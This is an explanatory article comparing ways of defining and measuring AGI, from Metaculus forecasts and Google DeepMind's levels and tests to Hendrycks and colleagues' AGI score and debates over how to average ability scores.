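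In 2018 OpenAI gave a program an extra reward for reaching screens that it could not yet predict well, which works a little like curiosity. In some runs the program found all 24 rooms, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the average human on every game in a standard set of 57 Atari games. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, which at 60 frames a second is about 370,000 hours, or 42 years, of continuous play.

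These programs could learn the game slowly but could not explain an SAT answer. Language models can, but they were not built to play the game. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* treats the question as resolved "in spirit" since 2020 because GPT-3 and Agent57 both showed surprising generality, but the unity rule exists to stop anyone from adding together the abilities of separate systems like these. The same post found that Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a computer through its screen, struggled with spatial relationships.

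There may also be little reason for anyone to try. At four decisions a second, 100 hours of play takes 1.44 million decisions, which would be expensive with a large model, and a company gains little from beating a 1984 game. Slowness would not disqualify a model, because the limit applies to playing time and the game can be paused while the model computes each decision.

The condition has also become a poorer test of learning, because a model might remember the route from the many maps and walkthroughs of the game online. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by using unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. A model that can do that may well be able to explore 24 rooms in 100 hours, but somebody still has to demonstrate it.

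### How the forecast moved

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into one probability distribution, and the median is the date by which the community gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* covers the early years of the question, as well as a companion question with stricter terms, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

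| When read | First weakly general AI | First general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| About early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
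| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| November 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The median forecast for the first weakly general AI moved almost 17 years closer in about a year, as language models improved rapidly. In March 2023, when the forecast date was a little over two years away, Leong (2023) wondered in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* whether this was the fire alarm for AGI. Between spring 2023 and June 2026, the median moved more than two years later, even though AI improved enormously. By late October 2026, it had moved about ten months earlier again.

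In that October reading, the community gave a 25% chance to dates before September 23, 2026, which had already passed. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the answer is the date when a qualifying system was first publicly described, and a system that already exists could still turn out to qualify. Some forecasters may have been thinking of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3.

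### The companion question

The terms for the first "general AI" set a higher standard and include harder tasks. The tasks need only be ones that "some humans" can do, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus terms. The Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also answer questions across many academic subjects, write correct programs for interview-style problems, and control a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. Again, a single system must do all of this and be able to explain what it is doing.

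Language models already do well on the academic and programming parts of the companion question. The robot task and the long Turing test are more likely to be obstacles. A system could pass every part and still forget what it learned last week, so the question is not a complete test for full AGI as defined here.

The forecasts have sometimes been inconsistent. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, someone asked why weak and general AI were forecast 11 years apart when superintelligence was expected about ten months after the first AGI. A reply said others had already pointed out this inconsistency. The October 2026 forecasts have the same problem. On a third question, Metaculus users expected superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI. Counting from September 2027, that is January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for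 the first general AI. Fewer people answer the third question, and medians from different groups need not be consistent. A superintelligence without good robot hands could also come before general AI, because it would fail the model-car test. But it seems more likely that many users answered each question based on its title.

Critics of both dates usually say that forecasters guess when something they imagine as AGI will arrive, without checking the written terms. There was good evidence for this in 2023, when the community gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four conditions by July 2024. The LessWrong essay on the Loebner Prize described it as hard to imagine how a system could pass the Turing test alone so soon. No system had qualified by the end of July 2024.

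The later drift suggests that more people began to read the question's terms. Anyone going by the title should have moved the date closer as models improved, unless their idea of AGI also became stricter. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader explained a bet on "no" by citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that the system be unified. That reading was sensible, but it makes the forecast less useful to anyone who wants to know about AGI. The September 2027 date may largely reflect when forecasters expect someone to make the effort to run a language model through an old Atari game and persuade Aguirre that the result counts.

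## Google DeepMind's scales, from emerging AGI to minimal and full AGI

A system either meets all four of Aguirre's conditions or it doesn't, but researchers at Google DeepMind prefer to grade systems by degree. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out their grades in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, the paper that quotes Gubrud's definition. They took the idea from the levels of driving automation, which let people discuss a partly self-driving car without first agreeing on what counts as a self-driving car. Legg, one of the paper's eight authors, described a simpler scale of his own in December 2025, and in 2026 he co-wrote a plan for measuring AI systems against people.

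### The 2023 grid

Morris and colleagues graded systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
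|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
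| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question. To grade a system's written English, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A competent system would write at least as well as half of them. Level 1 has no percentile, and level 4 was originally called "virtuoso".

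A general system is graded on how well it does at most tasks, so a competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. It does not need physical skills, although Morris and colleagues thought they would make a system more general. Legg's 2011 forecast, by contrast, included movement, and the stricter Metaculus question includes a robot. A competent AGI also does not have to be in use, because laws or costs might keep a capable system out of the workplace.

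Google DeepMind's researchers rated autonomy separately from ability, on a scale from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose to use a very capable system as a tool.

The grades in the table are estimates and can easily be wrong, as DALL-E 2's shows. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator an expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But their definition requires an expert to match the top tenth of people skilled at the task, and most people are not skilled at drawing. They added that DALL-E 2 might be only competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the instructions that produced its best pictures.

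### Why the chatbots of 2023 were only "emerging"

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs. They rated the chatbots as emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and therefore as emerging overall.

To be rated competent, a chatbot would have had to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. In mathematics, that means doing at least as well as half of the people who know the relevant mathematics. The chatbot would also have needed to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues considered learning essential because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for everything people will want it to do.

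Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought the same chatbots were already AGIs because of their breadth. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth matters but did not think it was enough. In their view, mathematics doesn't count as one of a model's abilities if the model can attempt it but isn't reliably correct. Much of this disagreement is about the word "AGI". Morris and colleagues thought competent AGI best matched what most people had meant by the term, so an "emerging AGI" is roughly a proto-AGI, despite its name.

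OpenAI's charter sets a higher standard, defining AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues matched this to level 4, so a system could be an expert AGI on their grid but not an AGI by OpenAI's definition.

Google DeepMind's researchers provided no benchmark and left open which tasks one should include, whether any should be compulsory and what share a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since people have uneven abilities too. Without those decisions, anyone who says that a model has reached level 2 is making an informed guess.

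### The "Sparks" experiments on GPT-4

Earlier in 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research had described GPT-4 in more dramatic terms. Their paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, reported experiments with an early version of the model while OpenAI was still developing it.

Bubeck and his colleagues worried that GPT-4 had seen the standard benchmarks in training, so they invented unusual tasks, much as a psychologist might. They asked it for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three rows of three on the book and laying the laptop on top.

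Their best-known task was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for drawing diagrams in scientific papers. The model they tested worked only with text, so it had to describe the animal by giving the positions of shapes. The drawings were crude but recognisable, and they improved over a month as OpenAI developed the model. When the researchers deleted the horn from the code, GPT-4 could put it back in the right place.

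"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, but also described the model's faults at length. Asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 answered 88 instead of 92. It did much better at such sums when it wrote out the steps, which suggested that it was bad at planning an answer before starting it. It also invented facts and did not learn from experience.

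Critics objected mainly to the method. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because the public version of GPT-4 was, according to Microsoft, less powerful than the one its researchers had used. OpenAI did not disclose the training data either, so outsiders could not check how new the tasks were to the model, a complaint Marcus made soon after the paper came out. Microsoft also had a conflict of interest, having invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the *New York Times* that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity.

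Bubeck and his colleagues admitted that their approach was "somewhat subjective and informal", which is a serious weakness if the aim is to grade a system. The horn test is good evidence that GPT-4 was doing more than copying a drawing it had seen, but we can't infer from a few striking successes how often the model would succeed or how many people would do better.

Despite its title, the Microsoft paper's assessment is close to the "emerging" grade that Morris and colleagues gave ChatGPT. Both groups thought the systems were general but seriously incomplete. Morris and colleagues also cited the paper as an example of the open-ended testing that an AGI benchmark might need.

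### Minimal AGI and Legg's full AGI

In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, Hannah Fry asked Legg whether current systems showed "little sparks" of AGI. He thought they showed "a lot more than sparks" but had not reached what he calls minimal AGI.

A minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things that people can typically do. Legg puts the bar there because a system that met a lower one could still fail at things we expect of almost anyone. If the bar were much higher, many people would not qualify, though we think of people as having general intelligence.

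By this standard, he found the systems of 2025 very uneven. They could use roughly 150 languages, and one had information about the suburb where he grew up in a small New Zealand town. But they were bad at learning a skill over a long period, as a person does in a new job. They also struggled to reason about pictures. For example, they often missed that a distant blue car may be bigger than a nearby red one even if it looks smaller, and they were poor at counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

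Legg's full AGI can do everything human cognition has ever made possible, including the work of extraordinary people who invent new theories in physics or compose great symphonies. He separates it from minimal AGI because a machine that can do what an ordinary person does may still lack whatever made Einstein or Mozart exceptional. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond full AGI, and he has tried several times to define it but has not been satisfied with the results.

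Morris and colleagues had matched Legg's definition of AGI to their competent level, but the two are only roughly equivalent. On their grid, competence at law means performing as well as the median person with legal skills, and a typical person has none. Minimal AGI therefore requires less specialist skill than competent AGI. It may require more on ordinary tasks, because a competent AGI needs to do well only at most tasks, while Legg wants a system with no surprising failures.

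The levels also need not arrive in Legg's order in every field. A system with uneven abilities could produce a new mathematical theory, which Legg places at the level of full AGI, while still miscounting lines in a diagram. It would not be a full AGI in Legg's sense, because that requires the whole range of abilities, and it would not be a minimal AGI either.

Google DeepMind's more recent public definition of AGI leaves unclear which of the two standards the company means. In September 2026 it launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. Legg directs the institute with Hassabis and James Manyika of Google. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This is close to minimal AGI if it refers to an ordinary brain, but it is Legg's full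 AGI if it refers to any brain that has ever existed.

### How Legg would test for minimal AGI

On the podcast, Legg proposed a test in two phases. In the first, testers give the system a large set of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they already know how well people typically do. If the system falls short on any of them, it is not a minimal AGI.

If it passes, a team of people then spends a month or two, perhaps longer, looking for something that people can typically do and the system cannot. They can test it however they like and look inside it. The task has to be cognitive, so failing to lift a box does not count. One failure means the system is not a minimal AGI, but if the team finds none after months of trying, Legg would say that for most practical purposes it is.

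The second phase deals with the problem that a developer can build a system to pass any fixed list of tasks. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed a test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million. When Fry asked Legg about it, he replied that a trading program might manage that and be able to do nothing else. A team free to choose new tasks would soon expose such a program.

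Testers can't prove that a system has no failures left, but with enough tests they can show that failures are rare. If a system passes all of 3,000 tasks chosen at random from the things people can typically do, testers can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than about one such task in 1,000. They should learn more from each attempt if they look for weak points instead of choosing tasks at random.

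No human would pass a test that ruled out a system for a single failure. A person with a 99% chance of succeeding at each of 1,000 unrelated tasks would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of succeeding at all of them (0.99^1000). Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by expecting less than 100% success, and Legg, a coauthor, now seems to be stricter. But he also described minimal AGI as the point where an AI no longer fails in ways that would surprise us in a person. On that reading, an occasional slip would be acceptable, and to rule a system out, testers would have to show that it fails at something repeatedly.

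Someone also has to decide what people can "typically" do. Most adults can follow a recipe, and very few can play the violin, but it is less clear whether reading a bus timetable or working out a percentage is typical. Legg did not give a cut-off or say who would choose the testers. A company that chose its own testers and cut-off could make the test much easier.

### The 2026 framework

Burnell and colleagues offer a more systematic way to choose the tasks. They use research in psychology and neuroscience to divide what the human mind does into ten faculties. The last two in this table combine the other eight.

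| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from images, sounds or text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements or actions on a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and noticing when something changes |
| Learning | Gaining new knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it later |
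| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's own abilities and monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions to problems in particular fields |
| Social cognition | Understanding other people and responding appropriately |

Burnell and colleagues place common sense under memory because they treat it as stored knowledge of how the world works. They count it as a learning problem if a system cannot take in a new fact, and as a memory problem if it takes the fact in but loses it by the next week. As on the 2023 grid, only what the system can do matters, so it need not learn or remember the way a brain does.

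The first step is to test the system on many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, so that a bad result shows where the weakness is. The tasks should vary in format, because a system may do well only on multiple-choice questions. Some should be easy for people but hard for machines. The testers should keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent organisation should check the tasks and the results.

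In the second step, the human baseline group, adults with at least an upper secondary education, does the same tasks.

This is a bigger change from the 2023 grid than it may seem. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's chemistry with that of people who know chemistry, while Burnell and colleagues would compare it with that of ordinary adults, most of whom have forgotten their school chemistry. A system that answered half of a set of university chemistry questions correctly might beat nearly everyone in the 2026 sample and still fall below the median chemist.

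In the third step, testers calculate an overall score in each faculty for the system and for every person in the sample. The system's percentile in a faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. The ten percentiles form its cognitive profile. Testers also have to estimate the uncertainty in each percentile, because a task may not measure what they think it does and a model can give different answers to the same question.

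### An invented profile

Suppose a system outperforms 80% of the sample in nine of the ten faculties but only 30% in learning, and each figure is uncertain by about five points. Its average percentile is (9 × 80 + 30) / 10 = 75. A second system outperforms 56% of the sample in every faculty, so its average is only 56.

Burnell and colleagues do not average across faculties, so they would still say that the first system has a significant cognitive weakness and the second does not. The first system might reason about a set of accounts better than most accountants, but if it cannot learn how a particular firm keeps its books, it will be a poor choice for the job. Its learning score is well below 50, even allowing for uncertainty, so it fails to match the generality of human intelligence. If it scored 48 in learning, we could not tell whether it fell short.

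Most people would fail in the same way. By definition, half of the sample is below the median in each faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above the median in all ten. But people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, so the proportion would be higher, though it could not be more than half.

This does not make the standard wrong, because people can compensate for a weakness by choosing suitable work or asking a colleague for help, whereas a company might use the same AI system in millions of different jobs. But a system that fails the standard may still be as general as many of the people in the sample. Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark for AGI. They would want further checks before drawing conclusions even about a system in the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, because no sample captures everything people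 can do.

They also admit that the link to practical performance is partly a hypothesis. There are good reasons to expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long projects, or one with little social understanding to handle a dispute badly, but researchers still have to show how large these effects are.

### What testers cannot yet measure

Nobody could reliably complete the learning row of that profile today. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the answers. Burnell and colleagues said they were working with academics on private replacements.

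The gaps matter because they include learning, one of the weaknesses that Legg named. Someone who graded a model only with the tests now available could produce an impressive profile by leaving out rows where the model was likely to fail. Creativity, by contrast, is missing because Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure it objectively. They would instead test abilities that contribute to it, such as producing many distinct ideas. They would report speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware.

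Another difficulty is that they chose to test whole systems, including tools and other software. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz may measure how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Giving the people in the baseline the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't separate searching from remembering.

Testing whole systems also means that the same model can have several profiles. The AGI Society reported that GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness. Its cognitive profile might too, since a harness that keeps good notes could raise a model's memory score without any change to the model's weights. Testing whole systems is reasonable if we want to know what a product can do, but it means that anyone who claims to have built an AGI should name the harness as well as the model.

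### Humanity's First Exam

Burnell and colleagues illustrated their framework with three hypothetical systems. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a ten-faculty profile of a real system by early December 2026. On November 24, however, it released *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of the simple tasks on which Legg's test depends. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy to explain and easy for people to answer. They also chose questions that it would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Legg similarly describes a minimal AGI as one that no longer fails in surprising ways.

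One question in Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of AI reliability, shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variations. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

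The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter measure, which requires a model to be consistently right on all four questions in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. The best score was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

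The lower scores look worse than they are. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right 0.98^4, or about 92%, of the time. So the stricter measure may mostly reflect the same few errors. A person who answered 544 of these questions would probably make some errors too, such as miscounting mugs. The models' errors would count against minimal AGI only if they were more frequent than people's or concentrated in one kind of task.

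There is better evidence that they are concentrated. Mistakes in visual perception, including misjudging positions or paths and miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols. Legg had named the same kind of weakness a year earlier, so it has persisted through several generations of models, though it now affects only a small share of answers.

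Google DeepMind also opened a public contest, which runs until December 15, for everyday questions that the best models still get wrong. It resembles the second phase of Legg's test, with the public as the testers. But the entrants cannot look inside the models as Legg's team could, and a single question cannot show whether a system would learn a new job over several months.

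## The AGI score built from human intelligence tests

Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system with ten percentiles, which they do not combine. Hendrycks and colleagues had already combined ten scores into one in October 2025. Their scale runs from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%.

The paper defines an AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of mental abilities. Its 33 authors hold an unusually wide range of views on present-day AI, and include deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Gato critic Gary Marcus.

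### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory grew out of Charles Spearman's 1904 discovery that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on all of them.

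Psychologists study such patterns with factor analysis. They give many people many tests, calculate how closely each pair of results goes together, and look for a small number of underlying factors that would account for the pattern. For example, people with large vocabularies may also know a lot of history, while neither result is a good predictor of how quickly they can compare two shapes. The analysis would then put vocabulary and history under one factor and the speed of comparing shapes under another.

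After about a century of these studies, the theory has three layers, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this scheme.

Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each a maximum of 10 points, and divided those points among narrower abilities.

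| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8: common sense 2/2, science 2/2, social science 2/2, history 2/2, culture 0/2 | 9: as GPT-4, but culture 1/2 |
| Reading and writing | 6: writing 3/3, reading 2/3, English usage 1/3, letters 0/1 | 10: full marks |
| Mathematics | 4: arithmetic 2/2, algebra 1/2, probability 1/2, geometry 0/2, calculus 0/2 | 10: full marks |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7: deduction 2/2, understanding what others know 2/2, planning 1/1, induction 2/4, adaptation 0/1 |
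| Working memory | 2: text 2/2, images 0/4, sound 0/2, combined senses 0/2 | 4: text 2/2, images 1/4, combined senses 1/2, sound 0/2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0: associations 0/4, gist 0/3, exact details 0/3 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4: fluency 4/6, avoiding invented facts 0/4 | 4: as GPT-4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4: perception 2/4, generation 2/3, reasoning 0/2, scanning 0/1 |
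| Auditory processing | 0 | 6: speech recognition 4/4, voice 2/3, speech sounds 0/1, rhythm 0/1, musical judgement 0/1 |
| Speed | 3: reading 1/1, writing 1/1, arithmetic 1/1, seven other tests 0/7 | 3: as GPT-4 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of the other 60. In the reasoning row, induction means finding the rule behind a pattern. Adaptation, a test GPT-5 failed, means working out an unstated rule for sorting cards when told only "right" or "wrong" after each attempt. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they didn't keep what they had learned from one session to the next.

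Part of the 30-point gain reflects new kinds of input rather than better thinking. Twelve of the points came from vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that use images or combine the senses, and the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded could not take in images or sound.

The scoring is rather coarse. A model gets 1 point for science if it is proficient in only one of physics, chemistry and biology, and 2 if it is proficient in two or more, so it could get full marks while knowing no chemistry. The paper specifies tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time and developers have less to gain from training on particular questions. But this means two graders may give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and expect readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

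A score of 100% requires more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many graduates could answer neither. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. They published scores for two models but not for a sample of people, so it is unclear what a typical graduate would score.

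### What the score would be in 2026

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, but the AGI Society pointed out that nobody had directly tested it on several other proposed components of general intelligence. Anyone who gives a 2026 model an AGI score is therefore estimating at least some of the component scores.

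The total has probably risen. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja (one of the score's 33 authors) and Laura Hiscott assessed how hard it would be to gain each group of points that GPT-5 missed. They sorted the advances needed into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and changes as large as the arrival of the transformer.

They put nearly everything in the first group because scores were already rising. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are as the viewpoint changes, scores rose from 38.8% to 59.7%. Sesame AI, a small start-up, had better voice models than the large companies, so they thought hearing had lagged mainly because those companies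 gave it low priority.

GPT-5's score of zero for avoiding invented facts also looked less permanent than the table suggests. It gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts on which a model scores better by admitting it doesn't know than by answering wrongly. Anthropic's Claude models gave false answers far less often, though still more often than people. Khoja and Hiscott thought only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough. Khoja had forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and he later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

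### Whether human tests suit machines

The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* calls the definition "very broken" because it rests on a human-centred theory. This is a serious problem, because an intelligence test is only a small sample of behaviour. Asking somebody to repeat a list of digits backwards is useful because psychologists have tested thousands of people and found that those who do well also tend to do well at other things that need working memory. We have no similar reason to expect that link in a machine. A healthy adult with GPT-5's general knowledge could also tell you what you both talked about yesterday, but GPT-5 scored 9 for general knowledge and 0 for this kind of memory.

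A test can measure a different ability in a machine from the one it measures in people. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, people choose the shape that completes a pattern. GPT-5 and other leading models did worse on it than most people. But Khoja and Hiscott report that when testers described the same puzzles in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The picture version largely tested the models' visual perception, so an examiner who saw only those scores would have underrated their reasoning.

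Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start with them. They also test each narrow ability separately and do not assume that strength in one implies strength in another. Separate testing handles the digit problem fairly well. It helps less with Raven's matrices, because the examiner has to know which ability the test measures to put the result in the right row. The practical solution is to give a task in several forms, which the framework allows but does not guarantee.

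Hendrycks and colleagues are also wary of "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to make up for a weakness. A model with a very long input can reread last week's documents and seem to remember them, and a model with a search engine can look up facts it would otherwise get wrong. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its tools and give it credit for the result, while Hendrycks and colleagues would treat the tools as hiding a gap that will show up in longer work. The same product could therefore do well on memory in one group's tests and poorly in the other's.

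Another objection is that the score leaves out bodily skill. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded it deliberately to measure "the capabilities of the mind" rather than the quality of a system's sensors or moving parts. They concede that their list is not exhaustive. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that can do almost all human work, including physical work, better and more cheaply.

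That is a reasonable choice for a definition of cognitive ability, but the paper applies it inconsistently. GPT-4 lost all 20 points for vision and hearing because it lacked the inputs, which is much like lacking sensors. One of the speed tests also involves moving a mouse pointer. A system with a perfect score might still fail the 2012 roadmap's test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, so the score is a poor guide to whether AI could replace a plumber.

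### Weights and averages

Equal weights are hard to justify from the theory, which doesn't imply that musical and speech skills should count as much as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their weighting is one of many possible schemes and say they chose it to prioritize breadth.

Modest changes to the weights affect GPT-5's score fairly little. If long-term memory storage counted double, the score would fall from 57% to 52% (57/110). If speed did not count at all, it would rise to 60% (54/90).

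The method of averaging matters much more. An ordinary average lets a system make up for a missing ability with strength in another, and Fourati (2025) argues in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that general intelligence should not allow this. Reasoning depends on working memory, and lasting knowledge depends on the ability to store it, much as a whole machine is often limited by its weakest part.

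Fourati uses the power mean, a family of averages with an adjustable setting, *p*. If the *n* abilities have scores s₁ to sₙ, then

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, *n* divided by the sum of 1/s. The lower *p* is, the more a weak ability pulls down the result, and at minus infinity only the lowest score counts.

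Suppose a system scores 90% in nine abilities and 10% in the tenth:

- Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82%.
- Its geometric mean is (90⁹ × 10)^(1/10), or about 72%.
- Its harmonic mean is 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) = 10 / 0.2 = 50%.

If AGI began at 80%, this system would be an AGI by the first average and a proto-AGI by the other two. A second system that scored 75% in every ability would have a mean of 75% whatever the setting, which is below the first system's arithmetic mean but above its geometric mean.

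The choice of mean matters for any threshold just below 100%. A system with nine perfect abilities and a memory score of 50% gets 95% on the arithmetic mean, 93% on the geometric and 91% on the harmonic. At 100% the choice makes no difference, because a system can average 100% only if it has full marks in every ability.

To avoid choosing a single value of *p*, Fourati proposes averaging M_p over all values from −1 to 1. The table shows each method's score for the two invented systems, along with Fourati's results for the real ones. GPT-5's arithmetic mean in the table is 58%, one percentage point higher than in the published breakdown.

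| Method | Nine at 90%, one at 10% | All at 75% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82% | 75% | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 72% | 75% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 50% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 70% | 75% | 7% | 24% |

On the stricter measure, GPT-5 is about a quarter of the way to AGI instead of more than half. But these figures depend heavily on how zeros are treated. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so its geometric mean should be 0%. To keep the formula from breaking down, Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth of full marks, which produces the 16%. With a floor of 1% instead, the geometric mean would be about 39% and the combined measure about 36%. No test can distinguish a millionth of human memory from a hundredth, so the 24% is much less precise than it looks.

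Fourati supports the lower scores by comparing them with results on difficult benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2's reasoning puzzles, both closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the scores depend on how hard the designers made the puzzles. Scores on an easier set would have been closer to 58%.

Another problem with strict averages is that they depend on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 gets 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati calculates that this score would drop to 19%, or 5% without weights, under a geometric mean of its five parts, because GPT-5 gets a zero for adaptation. Anyone who divides the abilities finely enough will find a zero somewhere, and it will collapse the whole score. This would happen to people too. A blind mathematician would get zero for most of visual processing and therefore close to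 zero overall, yet no one doubts that this person has general intelligence.

Some missing abilities matter more than others. Losing musical judgement leaves most other abilities intact, but an employee who forgot every working day would struggle in almost any job. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their average can hide a serious gap. Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but 0% for memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

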